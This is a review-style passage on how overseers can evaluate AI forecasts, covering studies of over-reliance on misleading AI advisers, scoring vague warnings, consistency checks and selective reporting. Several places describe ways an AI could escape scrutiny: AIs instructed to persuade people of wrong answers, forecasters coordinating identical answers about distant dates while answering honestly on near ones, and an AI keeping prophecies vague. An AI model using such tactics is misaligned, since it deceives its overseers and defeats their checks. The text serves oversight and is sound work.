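The abstract reports 21% reliance on the unhelpful assistant, while the discussion also reports 61%. Both figures describe people who had just seen the assistant make four errors in a row. The 61% comes from the first experiment, on questions where people's confidence had averaged about 21%, and the 21% comes from the third, on questions they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. People as unsure as those in the first experiment often change their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment and 3% in the third, so reliance exceeded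 chance by roughly 20 percentage points in both. The excess in the third experiment was not quite significant.

Participants did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on the early questions, they adopted the helpful assistant's answers 83% of the time and the unhelpful one's 53% of the time. But they did not carry this suspicion over to the fifth question. In the first experiment, people who had seen the results rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and most of them still took its answer. Sah and colleagues had likewise found that people follow human advisers they doubt. People also could not tell why the assistant was wrong. It had always been deliberately instructed to mislead them, but they thought accidental error was about equally likely.

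Volunteers in Pescetelli and Yeung's dot experiment identified good advisers without feedback by trusting those who agreed with them when they felt sure. Jones and colleagues prevented their participants from doing this. The participants were wrong about half of the first four questions, and the assistant agreed with them on half, so they could not judge accuracy from agreement.

Much of the assistant's influence came from its arguments. Several paragraphs of apparently competent physics are harder to ignore than a machine's bare assertion. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation with the assistant and only saw a message stating that a given answer was correct. They adopted that answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for participants who had a conversation.

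The fourth experiment compared the AI, now OpenAI's GPT-5, with human advisers. Everyone received feedback, and 263 people served as decision-makers. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. The experimenters called both "an advisor", but 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

That result does not show that people would rank an AI above a human expert, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, who argued against their own first answer about half the time. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for humans. It may have persuaded people because it argued better rather than because they trusted machines.

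A good record also made more difference for the AI than for human advisers. On the last question, people adopted the answer of an always-right AI 90% of the time and that of a half-right AI 55% of the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish. This seems at odds with the finding by Herold and colleagues that past success counted slightly less for an AI than for a person. The results may differ because Herold's human forecasters had no chance to undermine a good record with bad explanations. Some human advisers in the later experiment defended correct answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high.

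When the AI disagreed with people on the first question, before it had any record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% when the adviser was human. After four correct answers, the rate for the AI rose to 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only with evidence of failure. An overseer who intends to wait until an AI has earned her trust may therefore already have given it most of that trust.

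Across the four experiments, true arguments were noticeably more persuasive than false ones only for people who began with high confidence. At 90% confidence, an AI arguing for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than one arguing for a falsehood. At 50%, the advantage was about one point. Claimed foresight concerns matters that the overseer cannot see well herself, so her confidence will usually be near 50%. People who like effortful thinking were harder to mislead, but people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

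These rates should not be applied directly to forecasting, because the questions had settled answers, the participants had no money at stake, and the model was trying to persuade, which an ordinary assistant may not do. In comparable persuasion studies, including one that used forecasting questions, people's views typically shifted by 5 to 15 percentage points, while shifts here reached 48.

### When the AI predicts the person

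An AI can also predict what its audience will do. The hospital's AI might predict that the director will abandon the project. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied how people react to such predictions. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox.

In the basic task, Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. Participants can take both boxes or only Box B. The experimenters tell them that an AI system has already predicted their choice, and that it put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that they would take Box B alone. Participants don't learn the prediction before choosing, and nothing they do can change what is in Box B.

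| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. In the first study, 41% of participants who were told of an AI prediction took only Box B, compared with 26% of those who believed a spinning wheel had determined its contents. In the second study, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. The effect was no different when participants had first exchanged messages with an AI than when they had only read the words "AI system".

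Participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and in fact no AI had predicted anything. They nevertheless guessed that it was right 62% or 63% of the time. Giving up the dollar can make sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI foresaw, which philosophers call evidential reasoning. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, whichever choice a person makes. On this reasoning the expected payoffs are

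$$\text{only Box B: } 3a \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1 + 3(1-a) = 4 - 3a$$

Taking only Box B is better if *a* is above two thirds. On average, participants thought the AI was slightly less accurate than that, so the average belief did not justify giving up the dollar, even in evidential terms. Individual beliefs varied, but those who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it did. People with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar.

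Predictions attributed to human experts also have this effect. In the third study, 303 people read three everyday versions of the problem, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelancing platform. They made the choice that corresponds to taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases when the story mentioned no prediction, in 26.7% when an AI had made one, and in 36.6% when a human expert had. Some participants said that an expert seemed a more appropriate source. Jones and colleagues found AI more influential than people, but the two findings are compatible, because Jones and colleagues compared AI with laypeople in conversation, whereas Naito and Shirado compared two labels, one of which included the word "expert".

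In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each what the AI had predicted. The prediction was always "only Box B" for some participants and always "both boxes" for the rest. In the first group, the share taking only Box B stayed about the same. In the second group it fell, so by the last round the prediction of "both boxes" was right for 69% of people. Across the two groups, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the supposed AI did not adapt its predictions to people's choices.

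Some of this was probably ordinary learning, because people who find Box B empty round after round have a good reason to take the dollar. Even so, someone who counted only hits and misses would have thought the forecaster was improving. Predictions that help bring about their own outcomes can inflate a track record in this way. The participants' own estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. But in the last round, 31% of those facing the "both boxes" prediction still gave up the sure dollar, twice the share in the earlier study's random condition.

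Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* that belief in an untested AI's foresight resembles belief in astrology. Their 238 participants filled in sham astrological and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about their future investing, which the experimenters attributed to an AI, astrology or personality psychology. Participants rated each prediction on a seven-point scale for qualities such as validity and usefulness.

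People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. With other traits held constant, belief in the AI's predictions was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of belief in the astrological prediction, and 0.46 points higher for each extra point of belief in the personality prediction. People who believed in the paranormal or had a positive attitude to AI also tended to rate the AI's predictions higher. An analytical thinking style had no clear effect. Participants still rated the AI's predictions as about two thirds of a point more valid than the astrological ones.

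The correlation is weaker evidence of superstition than it looks, because the same people rated similar predictions on the same scales, and some people give high ratings to everything. The study also measured only belief, and participants had no decision to make and no outcome to check. Another result may matter more to an overseer. Participants who received bad news about their future returns rated the predictions 1.19 points less valid than those who received good news, whatever the source of the prediction. A director who hears that her project will fail may likewise doubt the forecast because it is bad news.

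### AI help on real forecasting questions

Experiments that ask people to forecast real events give less discouraging results. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) had 991 people forecast six outcomes that would be known at the end of December, such as the closing value of a share index and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea. Each participant could consult an AI assistant. One group had GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a second had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and the control group had an older, weaker model that would not make forecasts.

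The instructions worked as intended. When asked directly, the biased assistant was further from the truth than the good one on all six questions. It overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Yet both assistants seemed to help. The table gives the average error in each group, in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
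|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Instructed to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Instructed to be biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the difference between the good and the biased assistant was not significant. The good one did better only after the researchers removed a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. The researchers had not planned to remove it, so that comparison is tentative. The biased assistant's group did better on three of the six questions, including one on the number of commercial flights, where the assistant's own forecast was 46% too high.

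Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing numbers with a capable model improves people's thinking even when the model's own numbers are poor. Another possibility is that even a bad estimate puts people in roughly the right range, since few have any idea how many flights are in the air or how many AI papers appear in a month. The study can't show that AI help beats no help, because every group had an assistant of some kind. But it does show that improvement after consulting an AI is poor evidence that the AI forecasts well.

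The results for the biased assistant don't necessarily conflict with those for the unhelpful one that misled students. The biased assistant gave skewed estimates that people could ignore, on questions where answers could be wrong to varying degrees, while the unhelpful one argued for the wrong one of two answers.

How people use an AI may matter as much as its quality. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot study with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market on which people bet real money. Small teams discussed the questions, some with access to a language model, and each member then gave a probability. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the models on their own averaged 0.055. Ming afterwards sorted the people who had AI into three groups according to how they had worked with it:

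- 24 people mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 0.104, better than people without AI but worse than the models alone.
- Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made, and scored 0.317. They would have done better by answering 50% to everything.
- Nine reasoned back and forth with the model and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

The second group should worry an overseer, because asking an AI to check one's own estimate sounds prudent. Going by Ming's notes, these people seem to have used the model to confirm their first opinion rather than challenge it. But nine people is a very small group, members of a team influenced one another, and nobody assigned the working styles at random. The best group also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and fluid reasoning, so its members might have done well by any method. The pilot also did not fix when people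 gave their forecasts relative to the market's price. It offers a hypothesis for the larger trial Ming is preparing.

An overseer may soon consult several AIs about the same decision. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts for a city government in an online game. In some rounds they saw one number from an "enterprise AI" and another from a "personal AI". On average they shifted about two thirds of the weight from their own first estimate to the two AIs combined, roughly twice the weight that advice usually gets. If the hospital director did the same with two AI forecasts of 80%, she would move from 30% to about 63% and stop the project.

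A second AI is not necessarily an independent check. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that an adviser who can guess what a widely available assistant will say can shift its own number in the opposite direction, so that someone who combines the two ends up where the adviser wants. In their game, a crude version of this tactic made people's final forecasts more accurate because the experimenters were aiming at the truth, but an adviser with another aim could use it too.

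Results outside the laboratory vary with the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises several field studies of sales forecasting. In one, AI support at a bakery made next-day forecasts more accurate and cut waste, but total sales fell. In a large retail experiment, automated forecasts did best over short horizons in uncertain conditions, while human involvement improved accuracy over long horizons in stable conditions. A two-year hospital project combines a long horizon with uncertain conditions, so neither retail finding settles what the director should do.

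### Confident wording, sources and displayed reasoning

Language models tend to sound confident. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), readers interpret unhedged statements as confident, so a model can convey certainty without stating it. Training may make this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct.

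Readers act on that confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual people answered very hard geography questions with an AI's help. When the AI used words that signaled certainty, they relied on its answer between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. The researchers multiplied these rates by how often GPT-4o was overconfident on a standard knowledge test, and estimated that people would accept a confidently worded wrong answer in about 7% to 12% of cases. The questions were chosen so that participants would know little about the answers, which put them in a position similar to that of an overseer facing a long-range forecast, except that a trivia answer can be looked up.

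An obvious remedy is to have the AI display its uncertainty, but the effect depends on the form of the display. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which some people saw uncertainty marked on the individual word fragments of an answer, some on the relations it asserted, and some on the answer as a whole. Marking the fragments made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect its errors. Marking the relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they treated the AI's uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Marking the whole answer, which is the closest of the three to giving a single probability for a stated event, made people less confident in their own final answers. For a forecast, that may be an improvement.

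Sources, like visible uncertainty, can make an answer more acceptable without making it more reliable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. The 212 sources behind the 7% forecast about respiratory infections are useful to readers who open a few of them, but mainly reassure everyone else.

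The reasoning steps that many systems now display raise a similar problem. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage readers to see a mind at work. Readers who also think that mind is superior to their own have a reason to defer to it, yet the displayed steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper relies on argument rather than experiment, and it recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That would be a poor rule for the hospital director, who can check some of the AI's reasons, such as the missed delivery dates, without believing that the AI used them to reach its forecast.

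Advice can also make people surer of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), people planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the second study, some of the 300 participants were randomly assigned to receive an AI's plan, and they ended up more confident in both the AI and their own planning. The researchers had removed an important step from every AI plan, and people who relied on the plans tended to omit it too. Planning a camping trip is not forecasting, but the same could happen with a list of reasons why a project will fail. The director may check each reason without asking what the list is missing.

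Seeing an AI's evidence before its conclusion can partly protect people from relying on it too much. In ten fact-checking experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) varied what an AI assistant showed to human raters. Raters relied on it too much when it gave a verdict and a confidence score, but not when it gave only search results and extracts of evidence. Combining human and AI ratings was also most accurate with the evidence-only version. No source can settle a forecast in advance, so the finding may not fully apply to forecasts. But the director could still ask the AI for its evidence first, write down her own probability, and only then look at the AI's number.

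## Turning a prophecy into a claim that can be scored

The director can compare her probability with the AI's only if both refer to the same event, and a warning may not specify one. Suppose she also plans to send patients home sooner after routine surgery, and the AI tells her, "This policy will end badly." The AI will seem to have been right if more patients come back as emergencies, and it can still claim to have been right if they don't but several nurses resign. A prediction is an unverifiable prophecy when no outcome could count against it in time to inform the decision. An overseer can rewrite many such prophecies as forecasts, but some have no testable version.

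### Rewriting a vague warning

A scorable forecast specifies an event, a date, a probability and a source that will settle the question. It also makes clear which result would count against the forecaster.

The director starts with the event. "Badly" might refer to deaths, complaints, costs or resignations, so she asks the AI what it has in mind, and it answers that more patients will return as emergencies. Her group already records how many surgical patients do so within 30 days, about 6% in a normal quarter. The AI says it would call the policy a failure if the rate went above 8%. They agree on a deadline, the end of 2027, which is a year after the policy begins. The source will be the group's quarterly return, and if the return doesn't appear, an auditor will count the cases from patient records. Finally, the AI gives a probability. The warning has become:

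> In at least one quarter of 2027, more than 8% of surgical patients will return as emergencies within 30 days, according to the group's quarterly report. Probability: 70%.

A rate of 8% or less in all four quarters would count against the AI, with a Brier penalty of 0.49 instead of 0.09. (If the director drops the policy, nobody can score the forecast at all, which is a separate problem.)

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, think through borderline cases and name a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also recommend Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to ask what counts as decline. Metaculus suggests several narrower questions instead, such as whether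 the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. The director could likewise add questions about complaints and resignations.

If a question must keep a vague term, the parties should choose a judge in advance. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat product for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or even as a "restaurant", and the parties had to find an arbiter. The paper also describes a clearly worded question that produced a misleading result. It asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department never confirmed it, so the question resolved as "no".

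The director should therefore ask the AI, before the policy starts, whether the new question captures its warning. Otherwise, if readmissions don't pass 8% in the four quarters, the AI could say that its warning was about morale. The director should also claim no more than the question measures. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires that a question's headline claim no more and no less than its resolution criteria, so a "yes" here would mean only that readmissions passed 8%, and she couldn't report it as proof that the policy had ended badly.

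AI systems can now do much of the drafting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents turn news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 questions, then kept the 1,499 that passed automated checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication. An expert later tried to resolve a random 100 of these and found that three had no valid answer. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named source did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions would need to be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The director can avoid the more common of these two faults by looking up last quarter's figure in the named source before she accepts a question.

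### Why "likely" is not enough

A forecast needs a number because people interpret words such as "likely" differently. In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

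Specialists in one field can disagree almost as widely. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one of them took it to mean that 8% of slopes would avalanche.

Publishing a glossary of probability words does little good. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Without help, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, barely raised the overlap. Putting the official numbers in brackets after the words raised it to 66%, so even then many people partly relied on their own meanings.

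Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions much as people do but generally gave them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, so people will tend to infer a different chance of success from "success is likely" than from "failure is unlikely".

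A Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it can't be computed from a word like "likely". Some organisations prefer words because a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. That is a fair worry about how people will read a forecast, and the AI can respond to it by giving 70% and adding that the figure is rough.

### Predictions that resist rewriting

The director can make a vague warning definite only if the AI cooperates. If it rejects every definite version she offers and proposes none of its own, she has no reason to treat the warning as a forecast.

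A missing date is a different fault. "The new records system will have to be replaced eventually" is true of all software. The director can ask for probabilities by several dates, and the AI might say 20% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2031 and 70% by 2035. These answers commit it to becoming less worried as time passes. If the system is still in use at the end of 2028 and nothing else has changed, its probability of replacement by 2035 should fall from 70% to

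$$\frac{0.70-0.20}{1-0.20} = 62.5\%$$

An engineer may know that a dam is unsafe without knowing when it will break. An AI that is similarly unsure of the timing should still answer, expressing its uncertainty as rough probabilities for different periods. If it declines to give any, it gives the director no reason to act now rather than in five years.

The AI may also say that only it can see its evidence. If the evidence is in 10,000 pages of project files, the AI can point to the 20 that matter and somebody can read them. If it is a pattern that the AI picked up in training and can't explain, nobody can inspect it, but people can still score the forecast against the outcome. Hidden evidence becomes a serious obstacle only when the outcome will also come too late to guide the decision. The director can then ask the AI to use the same evidence to predict something that will happen soon and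 that her staff think improbable. If it can't name anything, she has no support for the forecast beyond the AI's own assertion.

The remaining predictions are those whose outcome won't be known until after the decision is made. Careful wording can't change that, so the overseer has to look for something else to score.

### What a distant forecast implies for the next few months

Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance that the hospitals will have to replace the new records system within ten years, and the director must decide this summer whether to continue. She asks what it expects to see by June if it is right. The AI predicts that staff at the clinic now testing the system will still be keeping paper copies. It puts the chance of this at 80% if the system is heading for early replacement and 40% if it isn't. Its overall forecast of paper copies should then be

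$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

An audit in June can settle that. The AI's answers also determine how far it should revise its ten-year forecast. If the auditor finds paper copies, the forecast should rise to 0.48/0.64, or 75%. If not, it should fall to 0.12/0.36, or 33%. If the AI would stay at 60% either way, the indicator it offered has no bearing on its warning.

The audit can help the director decide whom to believe only if her forecast differed from the AI's. If she too thought paper copies 64% likely, the result favours neither of them. If she thought them 30% likely, finding them would favour the AI by about 2 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute used this principle with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One camp put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and together they looked for questions resolving by 2030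 whose answers would most change their minds.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to rank such questions. They interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about signs that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of that risk. The ranking uses the expected change, so a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Yet the best question in that comparison reached only 3.55% of the highest possible score, which suggests that even well-chosen indicators leave most of a disagreement about the distant future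 unresolved.

A single indicator can also come true by luck. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites advice from Peter Scoblic and Tetlock to use clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is coming. A detailed scenario can supply such a cluster. *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, made many concrete predictions, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's creators did the grading themselves. A result like this is more useful than a verdict of right or wrong because readers can slow the rest of the timetable to match. However, it doesn't show whether the later events will happen at all.

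Accuracy on short-run indicators may not carry over to the distant event. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the long-run risks. An overseer who picked out the most accurate forecasters would therefore still not have known which long-run view to adopt. Short-run skill may yet prove useful over long periods, since nobody knows who is right about 2100.

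Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't occur. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on indicators, because a forecaster can do well over a few months by expecting very little to happen, and the same habit would make it miss a sudden break ten years out. An AI that foresees the break, meanwhile, may seem wrong until it comes.

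### Consistency checks

An overseer can find some mistakes without waiting for any outcome, by asking the AI related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for systems whose individual judgments people can't assess. If the answers break a rule of logic or probability, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

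Suppose the director asks the AI for three probabilities, in separate conversations. *A* is that the supplier delivers the last part of the records system by 30 June, and *B* is that every ward finishes its training by then. The AI gives 70% for *A*, 60% for *B* and 20% for both. Each number looks reasonable, but they can't all be right. Delivery fails 30% of the time and training 40% of the time, so even if the two never fail together, at least one fails no more than 70% of the time. Both must therefore succeed at least 30% of the time. In general,

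$$\max\big(P(A)+P(B)-1,\ 0\big) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\big(P(A),\,P(B)\big)$$

Anyone who could bet against the AI at these odds would be certain to profit. A bettor sells the AI two tickets, one for $0.70 that pays $1 if *A* happens and one for $0.60 that pays $1 if *B* happens. The bettor then buys a ticket from the AI for $0.20 that pays $1 if both happen, and so has $1.10 before any ticket pays out.

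| Outcome | Bettor pays out | Bettor collects | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | $2 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only one happens | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Neither happens | $0 | $0 | $1.10 |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) based a measure of inconsistency on guaranteed profits of this kind, using a more elaborate betting scheme. The measure let them compare violations of different rules on one scale and ignore trivial ones. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

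Early models often failed these checks. In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of cases, and GPT-3.5's did so in 52.6%. Both models seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of *A* given *B* to that of *B* given *A*, in more than half of cases. A year later, Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the event-and-opposite check 58% of the time on questions from forecasting platforms. It failed the check from the hospital example 24% of the time.

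Newer systems still have the problem when they answer related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the totals had a root-mean-square error of about 22 points (a mean squared error of 0.047). An AI assembled from several models can also be inconsistent because each model may give a sensible answer without access to the others' answers. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), three such answers about which party would win the 2026 race for governor of New York added up to about 134%.

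By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks, perhaps because it compared only outcomes of a single forecasting event. An AI that sees related questions together can easily make its numbers consistent, so the director learns more by asking each one separately.

### Why coherent forecasts can still be false

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. But stronger models are better at most things, and a model's error rate on a general knowledge test correlated with its Brier score almost as well, at 0.55 and 0.38. Of the individual consistency checks, one on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. On the news questions, forecasters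 that did worse on the event-and-opposite check tended to have better Brier scores.

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, because the rules of probability only restrict how forecasts relate to one another. Suppose the AI gives 90% to delivery, 90% to training and 82% to both. These numbers are coherent, but if the supplier is secretly insolvent, the first and third are far too high, and no consistency check will find the error. An AI that invented a false story and answered every question from it would also pass. Even a forecaster that knows nothing and says 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one in the hospital example. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

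Making a model's forecasts consistent is a poor way to make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks and saw no reliable gain in accuracy, or in consistency on other checks. Yuan and colleagues explain why with an election example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate.

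In their own tests, a language model not trained for the task reconciled the forecasts and removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the task removed most of the violations and improved the score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning behind the original forecasts, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the 9.3% seems to have come from weighing that reasoning. If the director finds a contradiction, she should ask for the reasons behind each number before she accepts a corrected one.

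### Scoring by agreement

An overseer can also score forecasts early by comparing them with one another. The overseer asks several forecasters the same question, keeps their answers hidden from one another, and rewards each forecaster for being close to the average of the others. If they are all trying to predict the event and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel, so the average can reasonably stand in for the unknown outcome. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

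Scoring by agreement fails when forecasters make the same mistake, because it penalises an AI for being right when the others are wrong. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that earlier in 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI went on to solve one. If one AI had agreed with the 5% and another had said 60%, their squared distances from the consensus, where lower is better, would have been 0 and 0.30. Their squared distances from the outcome would have been 0.90 and 0.16.

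Forecasters may also agree because one copied the other. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in how AI compares with them, but a correlation that high leaves little room for independent judgment. An overseer who wants a second opinion should not show the second forecaster the first forecast or any market price.

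Copies of one model are not independent of each other. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on the same Gemini model to decide how their 1,499 questions had turned out. The agents would not have annulled any of the questions, although a human expert found three in a sample of 100 that should have been annulled. The agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the source was admissible. They were establishing facts rather than forecasting, but copies of a forecaster could share a blind spot in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

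Forecasters can agree by coordinating, even if they have no blind spot in common. If two AIs both report 90% on every question, their forecasts match perfectly, whatever they believe. The overseer can penalize this by adding questions that will resolve soon and scoring those answers against outcomes. But the AIs can tell from the dates which questions will resolve soon, so they could answer honestly about next month while coordinating their answers about 2050.

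## Recording forecasts so that the record cannot be picked afterwards

A tipster writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half that its price will rise next week and half that it will fall. A week later, the tipster drops the 512 who received the wrong prediction and splits the rest in half again for a new one, repeating this each week. After ten weeks, one person is left, who has received ten correct predictions in a row. The tipster then asks that person for money.

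The Economist's *False hope* (2015) describes this fraud with 100,000 emails, enough to leave about 98 people with ten correct forecasts out of ten. The tipster was certain to leave some people with a perfect record, whatever the share did, so they would be wrong to credit him with beating the 1-in-1,024 odds that a guesser chosen in advance would face. They can't detect the fraud from their own ten emails, each of which arrived before the outcome it forecast. They would have to see the emails sent to everyone else.

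### Selective reporting without fraud

A company that tests forecasting AIs can create the same illusion without meaning to deceive anyone. A system that guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If the company tries 50 combinations of model and prompt, and each guesses independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets eight or more. The company keeps that one and quotes its record. The result is the same if one person opens 50 accounts, or if 50 companies test one system each and only the successful ones advertise.

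Bailey, Borwein and colleagues warned in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that investors can't tell how much this kind of selection has inflated a trading strategy's results, because analysts rarely report how many versions they tried. AI makes the problem worse, since an agent can try dozens of strategies before a person sees any results. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), Gencay built a system that records every strategy an AI tries and requires stronger results from the best one as the count rises. In tests with two language models and searches of up to 100 candidates, none of the AI's strategies passed the full evaluation, although some simple passive investments did. A strategy someone specified before looking at the data would face almost no penalty for the number of strategies tried.

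Few researchers take this precaution. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected its results for the number of versions tried. One study set its agent's attitude to risk to whichever setting had earned the most in the test period. It also reported five repeated trials, which show how much the results vary from run to run but don't correct for choosing the setting this way.

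A forecaster can inflate a record without hiding any forecasts, by choosing how many to make. In *Beyond chance*, Wapner (2025) imagines a forecaster who always predicts that a coin will land heads. After each miss, the forecaster makes twice as many predictions about the next toss, stopping after the first success. If the coin lands tails, tails, heads, the forecaster makes one, two and then four predictions, and four of the seven are right. The expected success rate for such a run is about 80%, although the forecaster has no skill.

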